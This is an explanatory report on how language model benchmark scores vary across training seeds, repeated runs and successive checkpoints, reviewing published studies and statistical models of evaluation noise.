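# Checkpoint and seed variation in language models, and what an evaluation of one snapshot can show

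## Checkpoints, seeds and the sources of variation in a test score

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, a list of numbers with billions of entries in most current models. At each training step, the program makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those predictions slightly better. A full training run can take millions of steps. The developer then tests the model, for example on mathematics problems or on requests for help with something harmful, and usually reports each result as a single percentage. That percentage would have been somewhat different if the developer had stopped training a little earlier or repeated the whole process from scratch.

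### Stages, checkpoints and snapshots

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of general text. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, defines post-training broadly as everything that happens to a model after pretraining. Its usual purpose is to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same order, with post-training meant to bring the assistant's behaviour into line with the company's published constitution.

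Developers often divide training into more stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six for one open model: pretraining, mid-training (further prediction training, typically on better-chosen data), an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

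A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints routinely, partly to recover from crashes and partly to keep a record. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of BERT, an earlier Google language model, and published 28 checkpoints for each of five runs. These were saved every 20,000 steps at first and then every 100,000, up to two million. In December 2026 the European consortium OpenEuroLLM also published earlier checkpoints, along with training logs, when it released its model Prelude 9B. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) explains that a laboratory can therefore pick a checkpoint and look up what was happening in the run at that moment.

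Testing takes time and involves many people. If the weights changed during testing, Monday's mathematics score and Friday's refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) would describe different models. So the developer freezes one checkpoint, usually from the end of training, as the snapshot to test. In Anthropic's card, "snapshot" refers more loosely to versions taken at various points during training, but the results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

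### What the seed fixes

The recipe is everything the developer chooses about training: the data, the architecture and the settings. A run is one complete execution of the recipe. Runs of the same recipe can differ because training involves many random choices. A computer generates these choices with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The seed determines the sequence of choices, so changing it gives a different sequence.

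Most of the attention goes to two of those choices, the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. Sellam and colleagues drew the starting values at random from a narrow bell curve around zero, and a shuffle sets the order. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) adds others, including how the data is split into training and test sets and the random computations inside some learning algorithms.

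Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, but it also uses a seed. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) points out that earlier work had let a single seed control both the starting values of the newly added final layer and the order of the data. Its experiments separated the two by running every combination of a set of starting values and a set of data orders. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which trained existing models to reason in Greek, the seed set the starting values of a small add-on to the network as well as the order of the data.

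Studies of "the seed" therefore vary different things. Sellam and colleagues changed starting weights and data order together. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models with different starting weights and another ten with different data orders. The spread in scores from varying only one of these may understate the spread across completely fresh runs.

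### An additive model of a score

The rest of this report uses three statistical terms. The standard deviation of a set of numbers is their typical distance from their average (strictly, the square root of the variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average). The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the scores one would get by repeating the measurement many times with fresh questions. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

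With these one can write a test score as a sum:

score = recipe mean + run effect + checkpoint effect + sampling noise

The recipe mean is the average score that the recipe would produce at a given point in training, over infinitely many runs with different seeds and infinitely many questions. Nobody observes it directly, so Sellam and colleagues estimate it by averaging over the runs they have.

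The run effect is how far one run falls above or below that mean. Researchers call its spread seed variance, although they normally report it as a standard deviation. Madaan and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints from each of their ten runs, took the standard deviation across the ten runs at each checkpoint, and averaged the results.

Scores tend to rise during a training run, but they also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. The checkpoint effect is the part of a score due to this fluctuation at the moment the developer saved the weights. Heineman and colleagues measure it as the standard deviation of the scores at a run's last several checkpoints, divided by their average.

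Sampling noise is the variation that remains when the weights do not change. It has two sources. A test contains a finite set of questions, and another equally good set would have been a little easier or harder for this model. The model also generates its answers partly at random, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and neither ever changes an answer, so there is no prediction noise. Wang calculates that the choice of questions gives each count a standard deviation of about 5, so the lead of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better.

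Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the two sources into one formula. The score on a question is the model's average score on that question plus a random part, and for a test of n questions with one answer each

variance of the test score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

More questions shrink both parts. Several answers to each question shrink only the part within a question. In Miller's illustration the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the questions, which gives a variance of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Four answers per question then halve the total variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. (The random numbers used in generating answers have a seed of their own, which has nothing to do with the training seed. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*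 (2026) reports tests of fixed checkpoints under three such seeds: on a set of 30 mathematics problems the scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even with 32 answers averaged for each problem.)

This approach is not new. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which measures how far repeated answers can make a score on a programming test more precise, describes its own decomposition as the textbook variance-components model. In that model, the variances add if the effects are independent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out this step and its assumptions. It also separates random effects, which averaging reduces, from fixed choices such as the scoring method or the temperature (the setting that controls how random the generated answers are). Repeating a test under one scoring method does not show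 what result another method would have given. The sum above treats all such choices as fixed.

It also simplifies in other ways. Run effects need not be small and symmetrical. Of three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos that differed only in the seed, two scored almost the same and the third scored far lower. Researchers also can't always measure the terms separately. If a researcher compares the final checkpoints of ten runs, the spread in scores combines run effects, checkpoint effects and any randomness in the answers. It doesn't include the effect of the choice of questions, because all ten models took the same test. Wang likewise notes that neither training curves nor repeated seeds can show data noise, however many runs or checkpoints one adds.

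### Two models, two points apart

Suppose that model A scores 70% on a test of 1,000 questions and model B scores 72%. Two different recipes produced them, with one run each, and the developer tested the last checkpoint of each run with one answer per question. The figures are invented. By the additive model, B's lead of two points is the sum of four differences, and nothing in the two scores fixes how the lead divides among them. All of the following are possible:

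| What lies behind B's lead | Recipe mean | Run effect | Checkpoint effect | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's recipe is better | +2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The recipes are equal and B's run came out well | 0 | +1.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| The recipes and runs are equal; B had a good checkpoint and kind questions | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| B's recipe is worse and chance hid it | −1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

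How likely each of these is depends on the size of its effect. Sampling noise is the easiest to calculate. The standard error of A's score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000), or 1.45 points, and B's is 1.42. If the two models had answered different questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of √(1.45² + 1.42²), or about 2.0 points, which is as large as B's lead. But they answered the same questions, and both tend to do worse on the hard ones, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error drops to 1.4 points. The usual 95% range for the lead, 1.96 standard errors either way, then runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 points, so B may not be ahead.

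Now suppose run effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and checkpoint effects have one of half a point. Each model has its own run and its own checkpoint, so these effects add 2 × 1² + 2 × 0.5² = 2.5 to the variance of the difference, raising it from about 2.1 with sampling noise alone to about 4.6. The standard deviation of the difference rises to 2.1 points, and the range for the difference between the recipes widens to −2.2 to +6.2 points.

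A longer test reduces only part of this uncertainty. With 100,000 questions of the same kind, the sampling error nearly vanishes, and B's snapshot is better than A's by somewhere between 1.7 and 2.3 points. But the range for the difference between the recipes is still −1.1 to +5.1 points, because each recipe has been run only once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs such a comparison requires. For these invented figures, ignoring sampling noise, the formula gives seven runs of each recipe for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Before that, by their own account, they had long compared single runs of different recipes, assuming without checking that two runs of the same recipe would get the same score.

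The more two models have in common, the fewer possible explanations there are for a difference in their scores. If A and B are two runs of one recipe, the recipe mean cancels out of the difference. If they are two checkpoints of one run, the difference can come only from checkpoint effects, sampling noise and whatever the model learned between the checkpoints. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a gap between their scores on the same test must come from the safeguards or from sampling noise.

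### Three claims that a test result may support

People use a test result to support three different claims, and the claims need different evidence.

One kind of claim is about these exact weights, for example that this snapshot, tested in this way, solves 72% of problems of this kind or refuses a given share of harmful requests. For such a claim, the run effect and the checkpoint effect are not errors but part of the model that the developer tested, and that people will use if the developer releases the same weights.

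Another claim is about a later or slightly changed version. Training may have continued for a few thousand steps after the test, or the developer may have fine-tuned the model again to repair a fault. The later version can also be a new release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced their upgraded successors on November 9. Anyone who reads a refusal rate in the September card and expects the same rate from the November model is making this kind of claim.

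The remaining claim is that a training recipe, such as a dataset or a method of safety training, produces models with a given score or refusal rate. Much published research is meant to support this kind of claim, since other developers can reuse a method but will never repeat the particular run that tested it. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the "artifact", the single model that an experiment examined, from the "procedure" that created it, and they observe that most published results about models like BERT rest on a small number of released checkpoints.

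## Repeated training runs: how far capability scores move with the seed

Two training runs with the same recipe end with different weights because training magnifies small differences. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a tiny gap between the runs can grow at every step.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small that gap can be. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both to the end on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness identical, so any difference between the final networks had to come from that change. Most of these tests used a small image classifier that sorted pictures into ten classes.

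To compare the final networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured any rise in training loss (the model's error on its training data), which they call a barrier. If there is no barrier, the networks are variants of one solution, while a high barrier means they have settled on different solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same kind of disturbance had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only disturbances about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Fine-tuning was far more stable than training from scratch, although longer pretraining sometimes made it less stable for BERT and for the open language model OLMo. They did not run the experiment on language model pretraining.

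*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed in one weight, by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the training data, one copy classified 41% of the test pictures correctly and the other 31%. By the end of training, both classified about 90% correctly, and their scores were only 0.12 percentage points apart.

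They also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points for the starting weights, 0.25 for the data order and 0.23 for the random cropping and flipping of training images. If these sources and the GPU arithmetic described below had acted independently, their variances would have added, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, but varying everything together gave 0.26. Any one source of randomness seems to be enough to make the runs differ, with a second adding little further variation.

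The same pattern appears in a small language model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of training with limited data, reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model in each of three conditions. The standard deviation in loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. So an experiment that varies only the starting weights may capture most of the spread seen when the data order varies too.

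The results of the two image studies seem to conflict on when in training the variation arises, but the studies introduced randomness differently. Summers and Dinneen trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then allowed randomness until the end of training, and still found nearly the full spread in accuracy. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once. The difference may be that the effect of a single late disturbance fades, while continued randomness keeps adding variation.

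### When the seed is the same

Training runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic: adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives zero, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 0.000001 gives 0.000001. During training, many units of a graphics processor (GPU) add their contributions to the same total, and in the usual fast method they do so in whatever order they finish. The seed does not control that order, which varies from run to run.

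Summers and Dinneen found that this alone produced a standard deviation of 0.22 points in accuracy, about as much as a new set of starting weights did. There is some evidence from language models too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that post-training runs with the same base model and seed did not produce identical weights, and that a 150-million-parameter pretraining run, repeated with its original seed, ended 1.3 standard deviations from the original's benchmark average.

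Engineers can remove this source of variation by forcing the additions into a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues found that this slowed the relevant part of training by up to 37.9% in one widely used implementation of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to each other. Newer methods slow training less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes deterministic training software with little overhead. Three 2,000-step runs using the method in *FoldAttention* (2026) ended with exactly the same weights, and the time per training step for a one-billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of the usual time.

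Reproducing a training run exactly helps developers find bugs. It does not reduce seed variance, because they still don't know what results another seed would have produced.

### Early evidence from BERT

Much of the early concern about seeds came from fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of the larger version of BERT across four tasks. The runs for each task differed only in the data order and the starting values of the new final layer, which held 0.0006% of the weights. Scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on recognising paraphrases and 7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on a sentiment task, which had 67,000 training examples, many more than the other tasks.

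Some runs on the smaller datasets failed, scoring about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Others did very well, and the best run on the sentence-inference task scored 77.3%, about 7 points above published results for the same model. One of the 25 sets of starting values came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. This suggested that some seeds might be good regardless of the task, and the paper recommended starting many runs and stopping the unpromising ones early.

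That advice makes sense only if a seed that scores well on one set of questions also does better on new ones. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training 60,000 image classifiers under each of several schedules and splitting the test set in half. Under the longest schedule, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half, so their advantage was almost entirely specific to the images in the first half.

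Fine-tuning the larger BERT was an exception. Jordan found real differences in quality between its runs, but not between runs of the smaller BERT. He also cites later work that made the larger model more stable by raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training longer at a lower rate, and correcting a detail of the optimiser. Some of the wide spread reported in 2020 therefore came from an unstable fine-tuning procedure.

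Sellam and colleagues extended the study of seed variation from fine-tuning to pretraining with the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of the smaller BERT model trained from scratch with different seeds. These models are all one size, and they fill in missing words rather than generating text, so they could not show how much a modern generative model's scores would vary with the seed.

### Ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model

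Madaan and colleagues supplied the most useful figures on how far scores move with the seed. They trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights, using the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Each run covered 210 billion tokens (fragments of text), with a checkpoint every 10 billion.

The table shows some of their benchmark results, in percentage points. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, HumanEval has programming problems, COPA has questions about cause and effect, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. MMLU covers exam subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. The last column is the standard error due to the choice of questions, calculated by dividing the published 95% margin by 1.96.

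| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Seed SD, final checkpoint | Seed SD, average over checkpoints | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
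| MMLU, answer by letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, answer by text | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | not given | 0.87 | 0.55 |

On HellaSwag, a final standard deviation of 0.12 points amounts to 12 questions out of 10,042. On HumanEval, 1.75 points is just under three problems out of 164. Even with ten runs, these estimates are imprecise. If run effects are normally distributed, the 95% range for each standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the true figure for HumanEval could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2 points.

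In most rows, changing the seed moves the score less than changing the questions would. A new seed changes the whole model, but all ten runs answered the same questions, so a test with too many easy ones raises every run's score alike.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Every run answers 500 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 400. The average score is 70%. Only those 400 questions make scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point. But a fresh set of 1,000 questions might contain more or fewer easy ones, so the standard error from the choice of questions is 1.45 points.

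Jordan gives the general formula. Let e be the share of runs that get a given question wrong. If errors on different questions are independent, then

seed variance = (sum of e × (1 − e) over all questions) / n²

where n is the number of questions. This is like the part of Miller's formula that covers variation within a question, with repeated runs in place of repeated answers. For Jordan's longest-trained image classifiers it predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the real one was 0.149.

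Under this formula the seed variance can never exceed the variance from the choice of questions. Madaan and colleagues write that the seed standard deviation is generally well below the 95% margin, but that margin is 1.96 standard errors. The seed standard deviation is larger than one standard error on five of their 14 tests: MMLU by letter, BIG-Bench Hard, the mathematics test MATH and, by smaller amounts, two tests of factual knowledge. The errors on those five tests can't be independent, so something must push many answers up or down together within a run.

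A plausible cause of the variation in MMLU scores is that different runs lean towards different answer letters. The models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that cannot do the task may still choose one letter more often than the others. If one run leans towards B and another towards D, hundreds of answers change at once. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between the texts of the answers, the average score rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation of final scores across seeds fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

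They also recommend scores based on the probability that a model gives to an answer, which change smoothly instead of jumping between right and wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the average score divided by its standard deviation across seeds was 46 for ordinary accuracy and 382 for the smooth score. Most of that gap arises because both averages include the 25% that guessing would earn. After subtracting that 25%, the ratios are about 17 and 26, so the smooth score's advantage shrinks from about eight times to about one and a half times.

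### The same average from different answers

Jordan's formula also implies that runs can disagree on many questions even when the seed variance in their scores is small. If errors are independent, ten runs would produce the average HellaSwag figure of 0.21 points if they agreed on 82% of the questions and each had even odds of getting any of the rest right. The totals of two such runs would typically differ by about 30 questions, but one run would be right and the other wrong on about 900.

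*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 50 pretraining runs of small models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in both their starting weights and the order and grouping of their training data. Average accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds of each size, and larger models beat smaller ones, as expected. The information about grammar and meaning that researchers could extract from the models' internal states also developed similarly across seeds.

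The individual answers were much less alike. As a measure of agreement they used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two runs would give the same answer if each chose at random but picked each option as often as it usually does. A kappa of 1 means that the runs always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found a kappa of only about 0.5 between seeds. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two runs give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions.

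Two training runs can get the same score while getting different questions right. For example, both would score 60% if they were both right on 45% of the questions and each was right on a further 15% that the other got wrong. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in image classifiers: accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, yet two networks disagreed on more than 10% of the pictures. One run may therefore be a fair guide to the average score of another run of the same recipe, but it is a poor guide to which questions that run will fail.

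Agreement between the PolyPythias runs peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) offer an explanation in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared the probabilities that models trained from five seeds at each size gave to every possible next token. In the first few hundred steps, the models mostly learn how common each word is, and their predictions become very similar. Then each model starts to use the surrounding text in its own way, and their predictions diverge even though all the models are improving.

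From about step 2,000, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again. Runs of the smallest hardly did, and ended training about as different as they had begun. The runs agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" or "of". They differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of a text's content.

Van der Wal and colleagues checked the 50 PolyPythias runs for any that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, using the four tasks where all the models beat guessing. They found only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, the same two runs whose training loss had suddenly spiked. Two of the ten runs at this largest size therefore failed, compared with none of the 40 smaller ones.

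### Larger swings

Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) wanted to compare model architectures at a scale university researchers can afford, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. To find out how large a difference had to be to be meaningful, he trained one architecture with eight seeds. Scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on most others. They differed by 8 and 9 points on two tests that ask the model to find a fact in a document and write it out. Differences were still large when he fixed the data order and varied only the starting weights. HellaSwag was again among the steadier tests.

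Allen-Zhu's figures look much larger than those of Madaan and colleagues mostly because they are gaps between the best and worst of eight runs, not standard deviations. For eight runs drawn from a normal distribution, that gap averages about 2.8 standard deviations. His 4-point gap on LAMBADA therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4, and his 9-point gap to about 3.2. Conversely, the results of Madaan and colleagues imply a gap between the best and worst of their ten runs of almost 3 points on ARC-Challenge and more than 5 on HumanEval.

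Scores vary less between seeds when they are averaged over several benchmarks. For a 3-billion-parameter model, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 under three seeds. The study tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model, and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points between runs with the same seed. Three seeds are few, but a consistent gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

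Scores after fine-tuning have also varied widely with the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a small add-on to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters per token. With three different seeds, the model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on their Greek reasoning test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error for a test of that size at ±3.4 points and concluded that training variance was roughly twice as large. If 3.4 points is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is closer to 2.5 times that. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

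The three runs show what went wrong in the low run more clearly than how often it would happen. The low run scored 35.6% on logic problems, against 54.0% and 56.2% in the other two. It also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 3% and 10%. In one such change of seed, the share of true statements that the model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it began answering "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. Other features hardly changed. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically 132 to 152 words long.

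The result undermined much of the pair's earlier work. Every accuracy difference they had found between datasets or training schedules was smaller than the 7.7-point difference between their best and worst seeds. One finding still held, a 6.9-point difference between training schedules, because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a study of AI agents that post-train other models, reports scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under three training seeds. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one in mathematics reached 5.6 and one in programming reached 6.9.

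### Why the estimates differ

The next table puts the studies on the same scale. The Allen-Zhu figures are estimates from his reported gaps, and the BERT figures leave out a task that was not scored in percentage points.

| Study | Parameters | Stage | Runs compared | Seed SD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* | 340 million | fine-tuning | 225 to 625 per task | 0.3 to 6.9 |
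| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | pretraining | 8 | about 0.4 to 3.2 |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 billion | pretraining | 3 | 0.25, average of several tests |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 4 billion | post-training | 3 | 0.7 to 6.9 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | pretraining | 10 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36 billion | fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 |

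The smallest and the largest model both had standard deviations above 4 points, so size does not explain the order. Both sets of runs were fine-tuning runs, and in both the spread came largely from occasional failures, in which BERT fell back on the most common answer and the Greek model answered "unknown" or gave no usable answer. When most runs score close together and a few score far below them, the failure rate is more useful than the standard deviation, but three runs are too few to estimate it reliably.

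How far scores move with the seed depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model. In the experiment by Madaan and colleagues, the final figure for COPA, which has 100 questions, was 17 times the figure for HellaSwag, which has about 10,000. By Jordan's formula, a hundred times as many questions of the same kind would reduce the standard deviation to a tenth. Tests that require a written answer add another risk, because a run can lose points for the form of an answer as well as its content.

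Scores near chance tend to vary little between seeds, because models that guess on every question differ little except through quirks such as a bias towards one answer letter. In PolyPythias, all the models were at chance on four of the eight tasks, so equal scores on those tasks are not evidence that the runs had learned the same things. When scores are near zero, a small absolute spread can also be large relative to the average. The final standard deviation on GSM8K was only 0.52 points, but that was about an eighth of the average score of 4.1%.

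When models are just acquiring a skill, different runs may acquire it at different times. Madaan and colleagues saw the MMLU score of a 13-billion-parameter model jump suddenly after about 800 billion tokens. If a second run had jumped somewhat later, a test between the two jumps would have shown a large but short-lived difference. Allen-Zhu's models were at this stage for many tasks. They could retrieve a stated fact but did no better than guessing when they had to combine two.

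Published sets of repeated pretraining runs seem to stop at 7 billion parameters. The three Greek runs used a larger model, but they fine-tuned it with a small add-on instead of repeating pretraining. In that model, different tokens use different parts of the network, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this design makes a model more sensitive to the seed.

For the pretraining of larger models, we have to extrapolate from limited and conflicting evidence. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models trained with different seeds came closer together by the end of training, but their largest had 410 million parameters, and two of the ten PolyPythias runs at that size went wrong. Madaan and colleagues observed that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores rose, and suggested that their estimates might hold for longer training. This is some reason to apply their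 figures to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text, but only a weak reason to apply them to a model many times larger.

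## Successive checkpoints of one run: score noise, loss spikes and collapse

Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times, but every run produces many checkpoints, and testing them costs far less than training again. Heineman and colleagues used checkpoints from the same run to measure how much scores vary near the end of training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, the highest and lowest accuracy on ARC-Challenge differed by 1.7 percentage points, or about 20 questions. If scores vary independently around a fixed level, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

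### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

Whether 0.4 points matters depends on how far apart the compared models are. Heineman and colleagues therefore compare a benchmark's checkpoint noise (the standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints, divided by their average) with how far the benchmark spreads different models apart:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over a set of different models trained with similar computing power

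signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Dividing by the average makes benchmarks with different units comparable. If the two averages are about equal, they cancel, and the ratio is roughly the gap between the best and worst models divided by the standard deviation of the checkpoint noise. For example, if the worst model scores 40, the best scores 46, and the standard deviation is half a point, the ratio is about 12.

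They chose these definitions because the ratio helps to predict what they call decision accuracy. A developer who has to choose between two datasets often trains a small model on each, and then trains the large model on whichever dataset gave the better small one. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models and the large models come out in the same order. Heineman and colleagues had models trained on 25 datasets, which gives 300 pairs. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone was much use for predicting decision accuracy, but the ratio had an R² of 0.63. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for.)

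The table gives some of their results. The ratios are for models with one billion parameters, and the decision accuracies come from using models with 150 million parameters to rank the larger ones. The smooth score measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Ratio, smooth score | Decision accuracy, smooth score |
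|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83% | 44.8 | 95% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 74% | 25.1 | 96% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |

A coin toss would order half the pairs correctly, so at this size the usual scores on MATH and GSM8K were useless for choosing a dataset. Noise alone would typically put 3.9 standard deviations between the best and worst of 25 equally good models, so their ratios of 1 or 2 are no evidence that the models differ. Above 3.9, the ratio is only a rough guide to how well a benchmark orders pairs. HellaSwag had the highest ratio for the usual score but ordered fewer pairs correctly than MMLU or ARC-Challenge.

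Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints removes some of the noise. When Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict the order of one-billion-parameter models, averaging raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more correctly ordered pairs out of 300. Averaging only the small models' scores gave 70.7%. On single benchmarks, accuracy mostly changed by a point or less, and it fell slightly on a few, such as SocialIQA. Averaging scores takes little compute, but it cannot remove the run effect, because all the checkpoints of a run share it.

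### What checkpoint noise reveals about seed variance

The same team also tested whether checkpoint noise can be used as a proxy for seed variance, which takes far more compute to measure. For each of the 20 repeated runs described earlier, they averaged the score over the last 20 checkpoints to cancel most of the checkpoint noise, then took the standard deviation across each set of ten runs. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with this standard deviation, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Benchmarks whose scores vary a lot between late checkpoints usually also vary a lot between seeds.

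This lets a developer with a single run find out which benchmarks to distrust, but not how far that run lies from the recipe mean. A run can finish two points below the mean even if its scores barely change across late checkpoints. Part of the correlation may also come from how the two measures are calculated. Both divide by the average score, so a benchmark with a very low average will tend to look noisy on both.

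Estimating score noise reliably takes more than a handful of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues treated the noise across the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter run as the true value and re-estimated it from random subsets. On most benchmarks, estimates from five checkpoints fell within 20% of the true value less than half the time. Estimates from twenty checkpoints nearly always did, partly because those twenty made up two thirds of the full set.

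The Allen Institute for AI, where the team works, has since used the method to choose its own tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes an analysis of the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter run and ten outside models trained with similar computing power. As a result, the developers replaced 1,000-question samples with full question sets where they could, and dropped several benchmarks, including BoolQ.

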